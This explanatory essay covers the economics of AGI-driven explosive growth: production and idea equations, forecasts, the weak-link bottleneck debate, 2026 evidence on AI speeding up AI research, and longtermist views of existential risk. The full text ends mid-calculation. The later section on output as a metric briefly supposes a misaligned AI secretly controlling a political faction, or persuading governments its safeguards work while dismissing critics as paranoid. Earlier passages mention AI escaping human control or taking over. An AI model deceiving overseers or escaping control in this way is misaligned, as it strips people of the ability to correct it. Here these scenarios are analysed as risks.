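# Economic growth and existential risk in the case for AGI's long-term importance

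## AGI, economic growth and the long-term future: the basic ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Writers on the long-term future often argue that AGI would matter because machines able to do research and run businesses would greatly speed up technological progress and economic growth. Many also argue that AGI could make one set of values or institutions last indefinitely, or that it could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the world away from people.

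### AGI and transformative AI

AGI is defined only by ability, so a system can qualify whether or not it is conscious or anyone uses it. The definition doesn't require physical skill. An AGI might design a bridge and direct the crew that builds it without being able to lay a brick.

Many related terms are in use, including "superintelligence", "human-level AI" and "high-level machine intelligence". In the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill explains that he chose "AGI" because it is probably the most common term and its definition is easy to understand. He adds that he does not want the term to rule anything out. Several different AI systems working side by side might have the same long-term effects as one AGI, and so might a system that still handles the physical world badly.

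Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which must be at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses the term for AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20–30% a year, according to her colleague Davidson (2021) in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

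Transformative AI and AGI could each exist without the other. Specialised systems that drive lorries, discover drugs and run factories might together remake the economy, but if none of them could teach a class or argue a case in court, there would still be no AGI. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay last updated in 2019, makes a strong version of this claim: the AI of that time would already have transformed society if industries had adopted it on a large scale. AGI, a system that can do any cognitive job, could also exist without transforming society if it cost more to run than the people it would replace, or if governments forbade its use.

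MacAskill treats the two concepts as roughly interchangeable for his purposes, as do many others. Keeping them apart is useful, though, because people disagree about whether the first would bring about the second, and defining AGI as transformative would make that disagreement impossible to state. Clancy and Besiroglu start from this disagreement in *The Great Inflection*, a debate between an economist and an AI researcher. Many people who work on AI expect the world to change dramatically once AI can perform most human cognitive work, while many economists doubt that the rate of change would rise so much.

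### Technological progress and economic growth

Technological progress means getting more output from the same inputs (workers, land, machines and materials). Economic growth means more output, whatever the cause.

Suppose ten bakers with one oven make 1,000 loaves a day. If the owner opens a second, identical bakery, output doubles although nobody has learned anything new about baking. If she instead finds a better way to load the oven, and the same ten bakers now make 1,200 loaves, output has grown through technological progress. Technology can also improve while output falls, as in a country whose workforce shrinks by 2% a year while its methods improve by 1%.

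Economists often write the relation as Y = A × F(K, L). Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Labour has long received about two thirds of total income and capital about one third, and under standard assumptions these shares serve as weights:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + ⅔ × growth of L + ⅓ × growth of K

In an invented but reasonable example, technology improves by 1.3% a year, the workforce grows by 1% and the capital stock grows by 3%. These contribute 1.3, 0.7 and 1 percentage points, for total growth of 3%. AI could in principle affect every term, by improving technology, adding machines or doing people's work. Models of AI-driven growth differ mainly in how they combine these effects.

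Gross world product is the usual measure of the world's output. Davidson describes it both as the number of people multiplied by their average income and as the total value of the goods and services produced worldwide in a year. The two are roughly equal because whatever a buyer spends becomes somebody's income. World output can therefore double if the population doubles or if average income doubles. Quality also counts, so a factory raises its output if it makes the same number of phones but improves them. For most of history, extra output went largely into feeding more people, and average living standards barely changed.

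### The historical record

According to the rounded figures in MacAskill's book, world output grew at close to 0% a year for the first 290,000 years of human existence and at around 0.1% a year in the agricultural era. Growth sped up after the industrial revolution, passed 2% a year only within the last hundred years, and has averaged about 3% in recent decades.

Because growth compounds, such percentages differ more in their effects than they appear to. Doubling times make the differences clearer. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

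| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Where the rate applies |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.02% | about 3,000 years | the world ten thousand years ago |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | the agricultural era on average |
| 3% | about 23 years | recent decades |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | "explosive growth" |

The last row describes a possibility that economists and AI researchers argue about. No large economy has sustained anything like it. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by 30% a year, ten times today's rate, and illustrates it with past technologies. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes; at ten times the speed, they would have needed seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and allowed half an hour of talk. By 2021 around 3.5 billion people were using smartphones,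 a change that would have taken about four years at ten times the speed. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply world output by nearly fourteen. Davidson also notes that whether explosive growth would be good depends on how it affects human welfare and the planet.

The older figures can be trusted only loosely, because historians reconstruct early output from thin evidence about population and living standards. Davidson thinks the data are so uncertain that growth may have stayed roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE instead of rising slowly. The rise in the estimates is also uneven, as growth seems to have increased until about the year 1 and then slowed for a thousand years. The modern record is more reliable. Since 1900, income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady pace, and growth in world output sped up until about 1960 because poorer countries were catching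 up.

Scholars also disagree about whether growth had a single turning point, at the industrial revolution, or accelerated several times. This was one of the main questions for *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for MacAskill's book. Nobody disputes that the world economy grows far faster now than it did for almost all of the human past. David Roodman, who studied the long-run pattern for Open Philanthropy, was struck by its instability. He wrote that if an economy grows faster as it gets larger, its output might eventually explode or implode.

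### Longtermism and existential catastrophe

The arguments about AGI concern periods much longer than the decades or centuries that growth rates describe, and they draw on an ethical view called longtermism. MacAskill defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave a practical reason for defending only the weaker view: society devotes perhaps 0.1% of its resources to safeguarding future generations, so for now both views imply that it should do more.

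The case for longtermism starts from the claim that people's welfare counts equally no matter when they live. MacAskill gives the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child later cuts herself on the pieces, the harm is the same whether it happens next week or in a hundred years. He also estimates that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and the population stays at its present size, some eighty trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person alive now. His argument also depends on the premise that people today can affect how those lives go.

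Anyone who accepts this has to give great weight to how long an effect lasts. A reform that makes every year better by one unit for a century adds up to 100 units, while one that makes every year better by only a hundredth of a unit for a million years adds up to 10,000. For a longtermist, the second reform matters a hundred times more, provided it lasts. Most actions have effects that fade or that later events undo, so longtermists look for the rare events whose effects would be permanent.

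An existential catastrophe is the clearest example of such an event. The term covers human extinction and any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance that one occurs. A high death toll alone does not make an event an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, but it does not qualify because Europe recovered.

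Many people might survive an existential catastrophe. Civilisation could collapse and never rebuild, or a worldwide totalitarian state could hold power permanently. AI systems might take control and leave people alive with no say in what happens next. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also counts value lock-in as a possible catastrophe, meaning that one set of values controls the future and is very unlikely ever to be displaced. If those values are bad enough, billions of people could live on in a world that has lost most of its potential.

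### Three arguments and two pairings

Research and most other work depend on human minds, which are in limited supply. The growth argument for AGI's long-term importance is that AGI would remove this limit, speeding up technological progress and economic growth so much that the change could rival or exceed the industrial revolution.

According to the persistence argument, people could use AGI to make values or institutions last indefinitely, because software does not age and its owners can copy it exactly. The values that guide such systems at the start could shape almost everything that happens afterwards.

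The catastrophe argument is that AGI matters because it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either of which would destroy most of humanity's potential.

None of the three ideas is new. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. As What We Owe The Future quotes him, the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His sentence contains both the promise of runaway progress and the worry about control. In 1951, Alan Turing had remarked that thinking machines would not die, a point the persistence argument later relied on.

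The two-part case for AGI's importance can mean either of two pairings. One joins growth with persistence, and its best-known statement is MacAskill's book. Robin Hanson quotes the central passage in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. In it, MacAskill argues that two features of AGI, potentially rapid technological progress and immortality in principle, "combine to make value lock-in a real possibility". MacAskill also compares AI with writing, in a passage that Schliesser (2022) singles out for criticism in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. According to that passage, writing gave ideas the power to influence society for thousands of years, and AI could extend that to millions. For the details, MacAskill relies on *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which claims that an AGI-run institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if most of the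 world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

The other pairing is growth and catastrophe, which is the context for Davidson's report. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on the risks of advanced AI and wanted to know how much AI might affect society and how soon, since a larger and earlier effect would strengthen the case for that work.

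What follows covers both pairings, which overlap. A lock-in of terrible values, for example, is an instance of persistence and, on Ord's definition, also an existential catastrophe. Individual writers also draw on both pairings. MacAskill's book also treats AGI that escapes human control as one of the gravest threats of extinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, begins with growth, specifically a century of technological progress within a few years. It lists hard-to-reverse decisions that this would force on people, including how to deal with new weapons of mass destruction and with autocracies that AI keeps in power.

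## How AGI could speed up technological progress and growth

Economists have described two ways AGI could speed up growth as much as the growth argument assumes. First, companies could build AI workers much as they now build machines, so labour would no longer be scarce. Second, AI could do research. New ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more AI researchers. In standard growth models, growth becomes very fast if AI can do all the work involved. Economists disagree mainly about what happens while AI can do most of the work but not all of it.

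### AI workers as a form of capital

Economists often give the production function this form:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

As before, Y, A, K and L stand for output, technology, capital and labour. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about one third. If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 26% (2^⅓ ≈ 1.26), while the number of machines that wear out each year doubles. As capital accumulates, replacing worn-out machines eventually takes all of the country's investment, and growth stops unless technology improves. Doubling both workers and machines would double output, but investment can't add workers the way it adds machines.

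AGI would change this if its owners could build AI workers and robots that do everything human workers do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the extreme case with a simpler equation:

Y = A × K + B × L

B is the productivity of human workers, and A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose every year each machine produces goods worth half its own cost, owners reinvest half of this, and 5% of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year (½ × ½ − 0.05). Once machines do most of the work, output grows at nearly the same rate, even with no improvement in technology. If machines also get better at building machines, the growth rate rises. The share of income that goes to wages falls towards zero, although wages themselves could rise or fall.

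Machines could speed up growth without replacing people perfectly. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If it is above one, machines can drive growth without more workers; if it is below one, the scarcer input limits output. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labour is at present no higher than one, and they treat whether AI would raise it as the central question. They cite William Nordhaus's point that wages would rise quickly if substitution were easy but imperfect, because machines would become so plentiful that even a slight need for people would make their labour valuable.

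Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap an AI worker would have to be. They hold technology constant and use figures for the United States: 165 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and a labour share of 0.7. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. For the cost, they start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Computer hardware supplied about 2 × 10^18 operations a year for each dollar, so the computing power for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, the economy would have to invest at least 20% of its output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries and well below those of East Asia. The calculation survives delays of a few years between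 investing money and having the new workers. Its weakest assumption is that AI software would use computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

Much of the economy also consists of physical work, which AGI alone could not do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better AI to solve robot control and mass production to bring down the price of robots. They compare robots with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this industrial expansion to start gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Trammell and Korinek point out that the robots would not have to become cheap quickly. If companies can build machines that do all human work, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying, however expensive they are.

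### AI researchers and the supply of ideas

So far technology has played little part. Most economists think that it drives growth in the long run, and they often describe technological progress with an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, published in 1995:

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

In this equation, g is the yearly growth rate of technology (A), R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is above zero if new ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

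Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the growth in research effort exactly makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have estimated λ/β at about one third, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. If researchers are a fixed share of a population that grows by 1% a year, technology improves by about 0.33% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress keeps slowing.

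In earlier periods, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, some of which improved farming. Today a richer society does not automatically have more people, so higher output no longer feeds back into research. Erdil and Besiroglu think this loop explains much of the historical acceleration in growth, and also why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed.

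AI researchers could restore the loop, because money can buy them. Suppose society spends a constant share of its output on AI research, so that R grows as fast as Y. Capital also grows as fast as Y, and b is the exponent on capital in production. With a constant human population, steady growth would require:

growth of Y = growth of A + b × growth of K

growth of Y = (λ/β + b) × growth of Y

The two sides are equal only if λ/β + b is exactly one. If the sum is less than one, an extra 1% of output pays for machines and research that later add less than 1%, and growth fades. If the sum is more than one, each round adds more than the round before, and growth accelerates. While people still do the work of production, b is about ⅓ and the sum is about ⅔. If AI and robots do all of it, b is 1 and the sum is about 1⅓. Erdil and Besiroglu use a slightly lower figure of 0.32 for λ/β and find that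 growth accelerates whenever b is above 0.68. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already shown that such a loop can make growth accelerate even if machines do not easily replace people, provided capital has a large enough role in both production and research.

The following table gives the long-run results for a population that grows by 1% a year, with λ/β at one third.

| Work that AI can do | Result in the model |
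|---|---|
| None | Technology improves by about 0.33% a year |
| Research only | Technology improves by about 0.5% a year, after a temporary surge |
| Production only | Output grows fast as machines build machines, and faster still as technology improves |
| Research and production | Growth keeps accelerating |

The figure for research alone comes from Trammell and Korinek, who simplify production to A × L. It looks small, but the temporary surge that precedes it could be large. They estimate that, if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of these chips has doubled roughly every ten months. Companies and governments could also move a lot of money into research, since information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of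 US output. The surge might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production as well.

The estimate of one third may also be wrong for AI. It comes from human researchers, whose average ability has probably fallen as more people have entered research, whereas companies could copy their best AI system. According to Trammell and Korinek, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that λ/β would be about three fifths without this decline in ability. The ratio may be about five for semiconductors and seems to be above one for software efficiency. If the ratio is above one, automating research would by itself make growth accelerate.

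Some models give much lower growth. If experiments have to be done in sequence, adding researchers helps only up to a limit. Competition could discourage investment, because a company earns less from an invention if a better one replaces it within months. Research may also depend on information from ordinary economic activity, in which case millions of virtual researchers would have to wait for it.

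In the models' equations, accelerating growth reaches infinity at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. Real output cannot become infinite, so the models must leave out something that would eventually slow growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a definite date. It does so only if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero.

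### Forecasts of explosive growth

Robin Hanson made an early calculation of this kind in 2001. In his model, the economy grew by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence was widely used and by around 40% a year afterwards, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

Davidson's 2021 report examined a range of growth models and the historical record. Erdil and Besiroglu describe his conclusion as a tentative 30% probability of explosive growth this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. They themselves estimate that widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by 2100. They measure the 30% growth rate that counts as explosive from the highest previous level of world output, so a recovery from a disaster does not qualify. They also warn against confidence in their estimate, since it applies models to conditions that no economist has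 observed.

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI released GATE, a computer model in which spending on computing power and better algorithms increases the share of tasks that AI can do. This raises output, part of which pays for more computing power. Users can change the assumptions and see how growth responds. The results depend heavily on how much computing power it would take to automate all tasks, which researchers cannot yet measure.

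### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more specific forecast, about technology rather than output. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. When they wrote in 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could run about ten times as many models of a given ability as a year earlier. Together these trends would increase the number of AI researchers 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this growth 600 times faster, comparing yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%.

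AI research effort would matter little while it was tiny or while AI could not do most of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore start their calculation when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they expect within two decades. Using an idea equation like the one above, they find that total research effort has to increase 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress.

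A rough check gives a similar figure. Research effort that grows by 4% a year increases about fiftyfold in a century, and maintaining today's pace of progress takes all of that increase because ideas get harder to find. Making the same progress in a decade requires at least another tenfold increase, to about 500 times today's level by the end of the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios for the ten years after AI matches human research effort:

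| | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No further growth | Grows 2-fold a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Grows 2.5-fold a year | Grows 5-fold a year |
| Computing power for running models | Grows 2-fold a year | Grows 2.5-fold a year |
| Total increase in AI research effort | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

Even the conservative scenario would produce more than three hundred years' worth of progress in ten years. The aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms without new hardware. For the loop to keep going, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate progress.

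Thinking is only one part of research, and many experiments are expensive or cannot go faster. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for patients to respond. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a century of progress would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort. They give several reasons to think physical limits would not prevent the acceleration. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Demand for laboratory equipment and robots would also attract a lot of investment.

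The conservative scenario still exceeds the revised requirement a thousandfold, so moderate errors in the trends would not change the conclusion. The assumption about experiments matters much more. A tenfold allowance may be generous if extra thinking can replace experiments, but if research requires both, more thinking could eventually stop helping.

### The bottleneck objection

A simple example shows how a bottleneck works. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, such as design and construction, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task, total output is

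Y = 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

At first the economy produces one unit of each task, so total output is 1. AI then makes design much cheaper, while construction stays the same:

| Amount of design | Amount of construction | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |

Unlimited design only doubles total output. The effect is smaller for a task that accounts for less of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so by the same reasoning unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. But with an elasticity above one, unlimited design would make total output unlimited, because the economy could use design in place of construction.

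Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to an economy where machines can do a growing share of many tasks. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, growth is steady if each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that only people can still do. Workers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which continue to limit total output. The model helps explain how two centuries of automation could have coincided with roughly steady growth.

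Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. They still have to decide which calculation to run or which hypothesis to test. He thinks AI could well accelerate growth, but only after it has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on his essay to argue that the gains will be modest in the medium term even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

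Some forecasts for the coming decade are very low. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Aghion and Bunel do the same kind of calculation with different data and get 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates amount to gains of under 1% and about 7%. Trammell and Korinek note that both studies focus on production and largely leave out research. The estimates are therefore more informative about near-term AI tools than about AGI, and they fit the view that AI is a "normal technology" whose benefits spread slowly.

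Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look for the effects of weak links in the past. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation has therefore come from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation, though economic growth is a broader measure than productivity growth.

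The results come from a preliminary draft. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they describe as heroic.

They then use the same model to project future growth. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

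Small changes to such a model can move these dates by decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from an earlier version of the paper, which put output only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion some time after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. Its author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

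Pascual Restrepo's result falls between these positions. He finds that once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, output grows in line with computing power. Growth could then be very fast without rising towards infinity. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The economy could grow close to that fast only if chip factories and power stations could expand as quickly and, on Restrepo's account, only after AI had taken over all the essential work.

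Economists who expect faster growth have several replies. Trammell and Korinek accept that technology has always created new tasks for people, but they argue that human abilities are finite, so machines that match all of them could also do any new task. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu object that many critics name a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would allow.

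Land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if the supply of these resources is fixed and their share of income stays at 5%, full automation would still raise the steady growth rate from about 1.5 to about 20 times the rate of technological progress. If resources came to limit production, growth would eventually stop. They think this limit is far off, since humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

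The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Even in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once no weak links are left, and AGI by definition could do essentially all cognitive work. The remaining weak links would be physical work, jobs that the law reserves for people, and services such as childcare or sport in which customers want a human. The two sides mainly disagree about how long these would hold back the rest of the economy. Governments could also slow the process deliberately, although Erdil and Besiroglu doubt this would work for long without lasting global cooperation.

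### The evidence in late 2026

If AI can speed up research, the effect should appear early at AI companies, which use their own systems to build better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code from 2023 and, from 2025, coding agents that could write and edit whole files.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this process is strong enough to sustain itself. By a self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI progress would continue to speed up even if companies added no more staff or computing power. In their model this happens if the product of three effects is greater than one:

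- the return to research, meaning the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort;
- the effect of better algorithms on AI capability;
- the effect of more capable AI on research effort.

They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On this index, a threefold improvement in algorithms adds about seven points. The product is then greater than one if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

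The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, or roughly 60% of what the model requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true figure even lower.

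However, 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the effect of each point to rise as AI becomes more useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure researchers' use of AI, which may be a poor guide to how much they gain from it.

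Direct measures of the gain vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report the following:

- Technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, put their productivity gain at between 1.4-fold and 2-fold.
- At Anthropic, the amount of code that each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by AI, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

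Despite these gains, Anthropic reported in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. The bottleneck argument offers one possible explanation, since AI research requires ideas, data and computing power for experiments as well as code. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, consider another possibility, that AI agents have mainly made the easy improvements. They compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but cannot reach the higher branches. If so, an early burst of progress could soon fade.

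Faster AI progress would not prove that the progress had become self-sustaining. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and build on shared results. AI companies have been rapidly adding staff and chips, so researchers would have to separate the effect of these additions from the effect of better AI.

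In a simulation using the same kind of model, Davidson and colleagues get a much more dramatic result, with growth reaching a singularity within six years. The two papers share an author, Basil Halperin. Their results are compatible because the simulation assumes that AI already does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been with people still doing much of the work.

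They also warn that their calculation is uncertain, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets and some algorithms may improve AI only when companies also use more computing power. Two of them describe the numbers as "very loose" in a July note on the paper, METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters also disagree. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

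Faster AI research might also do little for the wider economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve soonest at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

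## Why growth is used as the measure of importance, and what it leaves open

Writers use growth to express AGI's importance mostly for practical reasons. If the forecasts of explosive growth are right, the world of 2100 will look very different from today's. But the growth argument is also about the next million years, and even a dramatic change may have no effect that lasts that long, so getting from fast growth to long-term importance takes further premises.

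### Why writers choose growth

Growth lets writers compare AGI with past events. Ben Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, its closest analogues in world history will be the Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming, and the industrial revolution. Both appear in the long-run record as a rise in the growth rate, so a forecast of 30% growth places AGI on the same scale. Garfinkel also says that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the computer, typically lead to broad economic, military and political change, but slowly and unevenly, which suggests that AGI might do the same.

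A growth rate is also something people can check. Without a number, two forecasters could disagree about whether AI had become "transformative" and have no way to settle it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly uses output to define a "slow takeoff" of AI as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling over four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one year.

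The third attraction is that growth does not depend on whether AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misaligned systems could build factories and do research as fast as aligned ones. *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI could cause explosive growth and scientific progress this century. Karnofsky thinks it is very unclear whether the result would be good or bad. A reader who doubts that AI systems will act against their developers can still accept that AGI would be a very big event. But a growth rate measures only the size of a change, not whether the change is good or whether it lasts.

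### What output figures can miss

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects that the decisive events could happen before output accelerates. He is most concerned with the "point of no return", the date when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might result from different AI abilities and follow them after different delays.

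He gives several reasons why growth could come after the existential risk. To speed up the whole world economy, companies would have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms. They would also need AI that costs less than human workers. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it might still be clever enough to secretly control a political faction. A misaligned system might only have to persuade governments that its safeguards worked and that the people calling for more were paranoid, without seizing power itself. Rival superpowers could also keep their best AI off the market and use it only themselves.

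Kokotajlo uses European conquest to show that control of much of the world can change hands without a visible change in the growth of world output. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Conquest could also be quick, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years.

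Kokotajlo accepts that the analogy is loose and that the point of no return could instead come during the acceleration or years after it. His argument still shows that slow growth would be poor evidence of safety. It also matters for the debate about bottlenecks, because if they hold back output for decades after AI becomes very capable, there is more time for the point of no return to pass while growth looks normal.

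Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, finds a deeper problem with output as a measure. Statisticians calculate real growth as an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each:

growth = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + …

Here s is a good's share of spending and g is the yearly growth in its quantity. In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year once they are established. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a larger share of their money on music:

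| Spending on food | Spending on string quartets | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.4% |

People have as much food and music as they would have had anyway, yet measured growth falls towards 1%. Statisticians could in principle correct output figures for free software or home cooking, but no such correction would solve this problem, which arises because people have different tastes and spend their money differently as they get richer.

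Trammell argues that although people usually live better in richer countries and richer centuries, this does not show that the richer of two possible futures would be better. An automated economy could produce vastly more of everything that exists today and also invent so many new, slower-growing goods that measured growth stayed low. He thinks there is about an even chance that growth will never exceed ten times its current rate, although he also takes seriously the possibility of full automation making it millions of times faster. His examples are deliberately simple, and nobody knows how people's tastes would change in such an economy. He suggests using several measures, such as energy consumption to track how fast humanity uses up the universe's resources.

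### Why growth must end

Even a perfect measure of output could not keep rising at today's rate for long by longtermist standards. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest economies. After 8,200 years the economy would be

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

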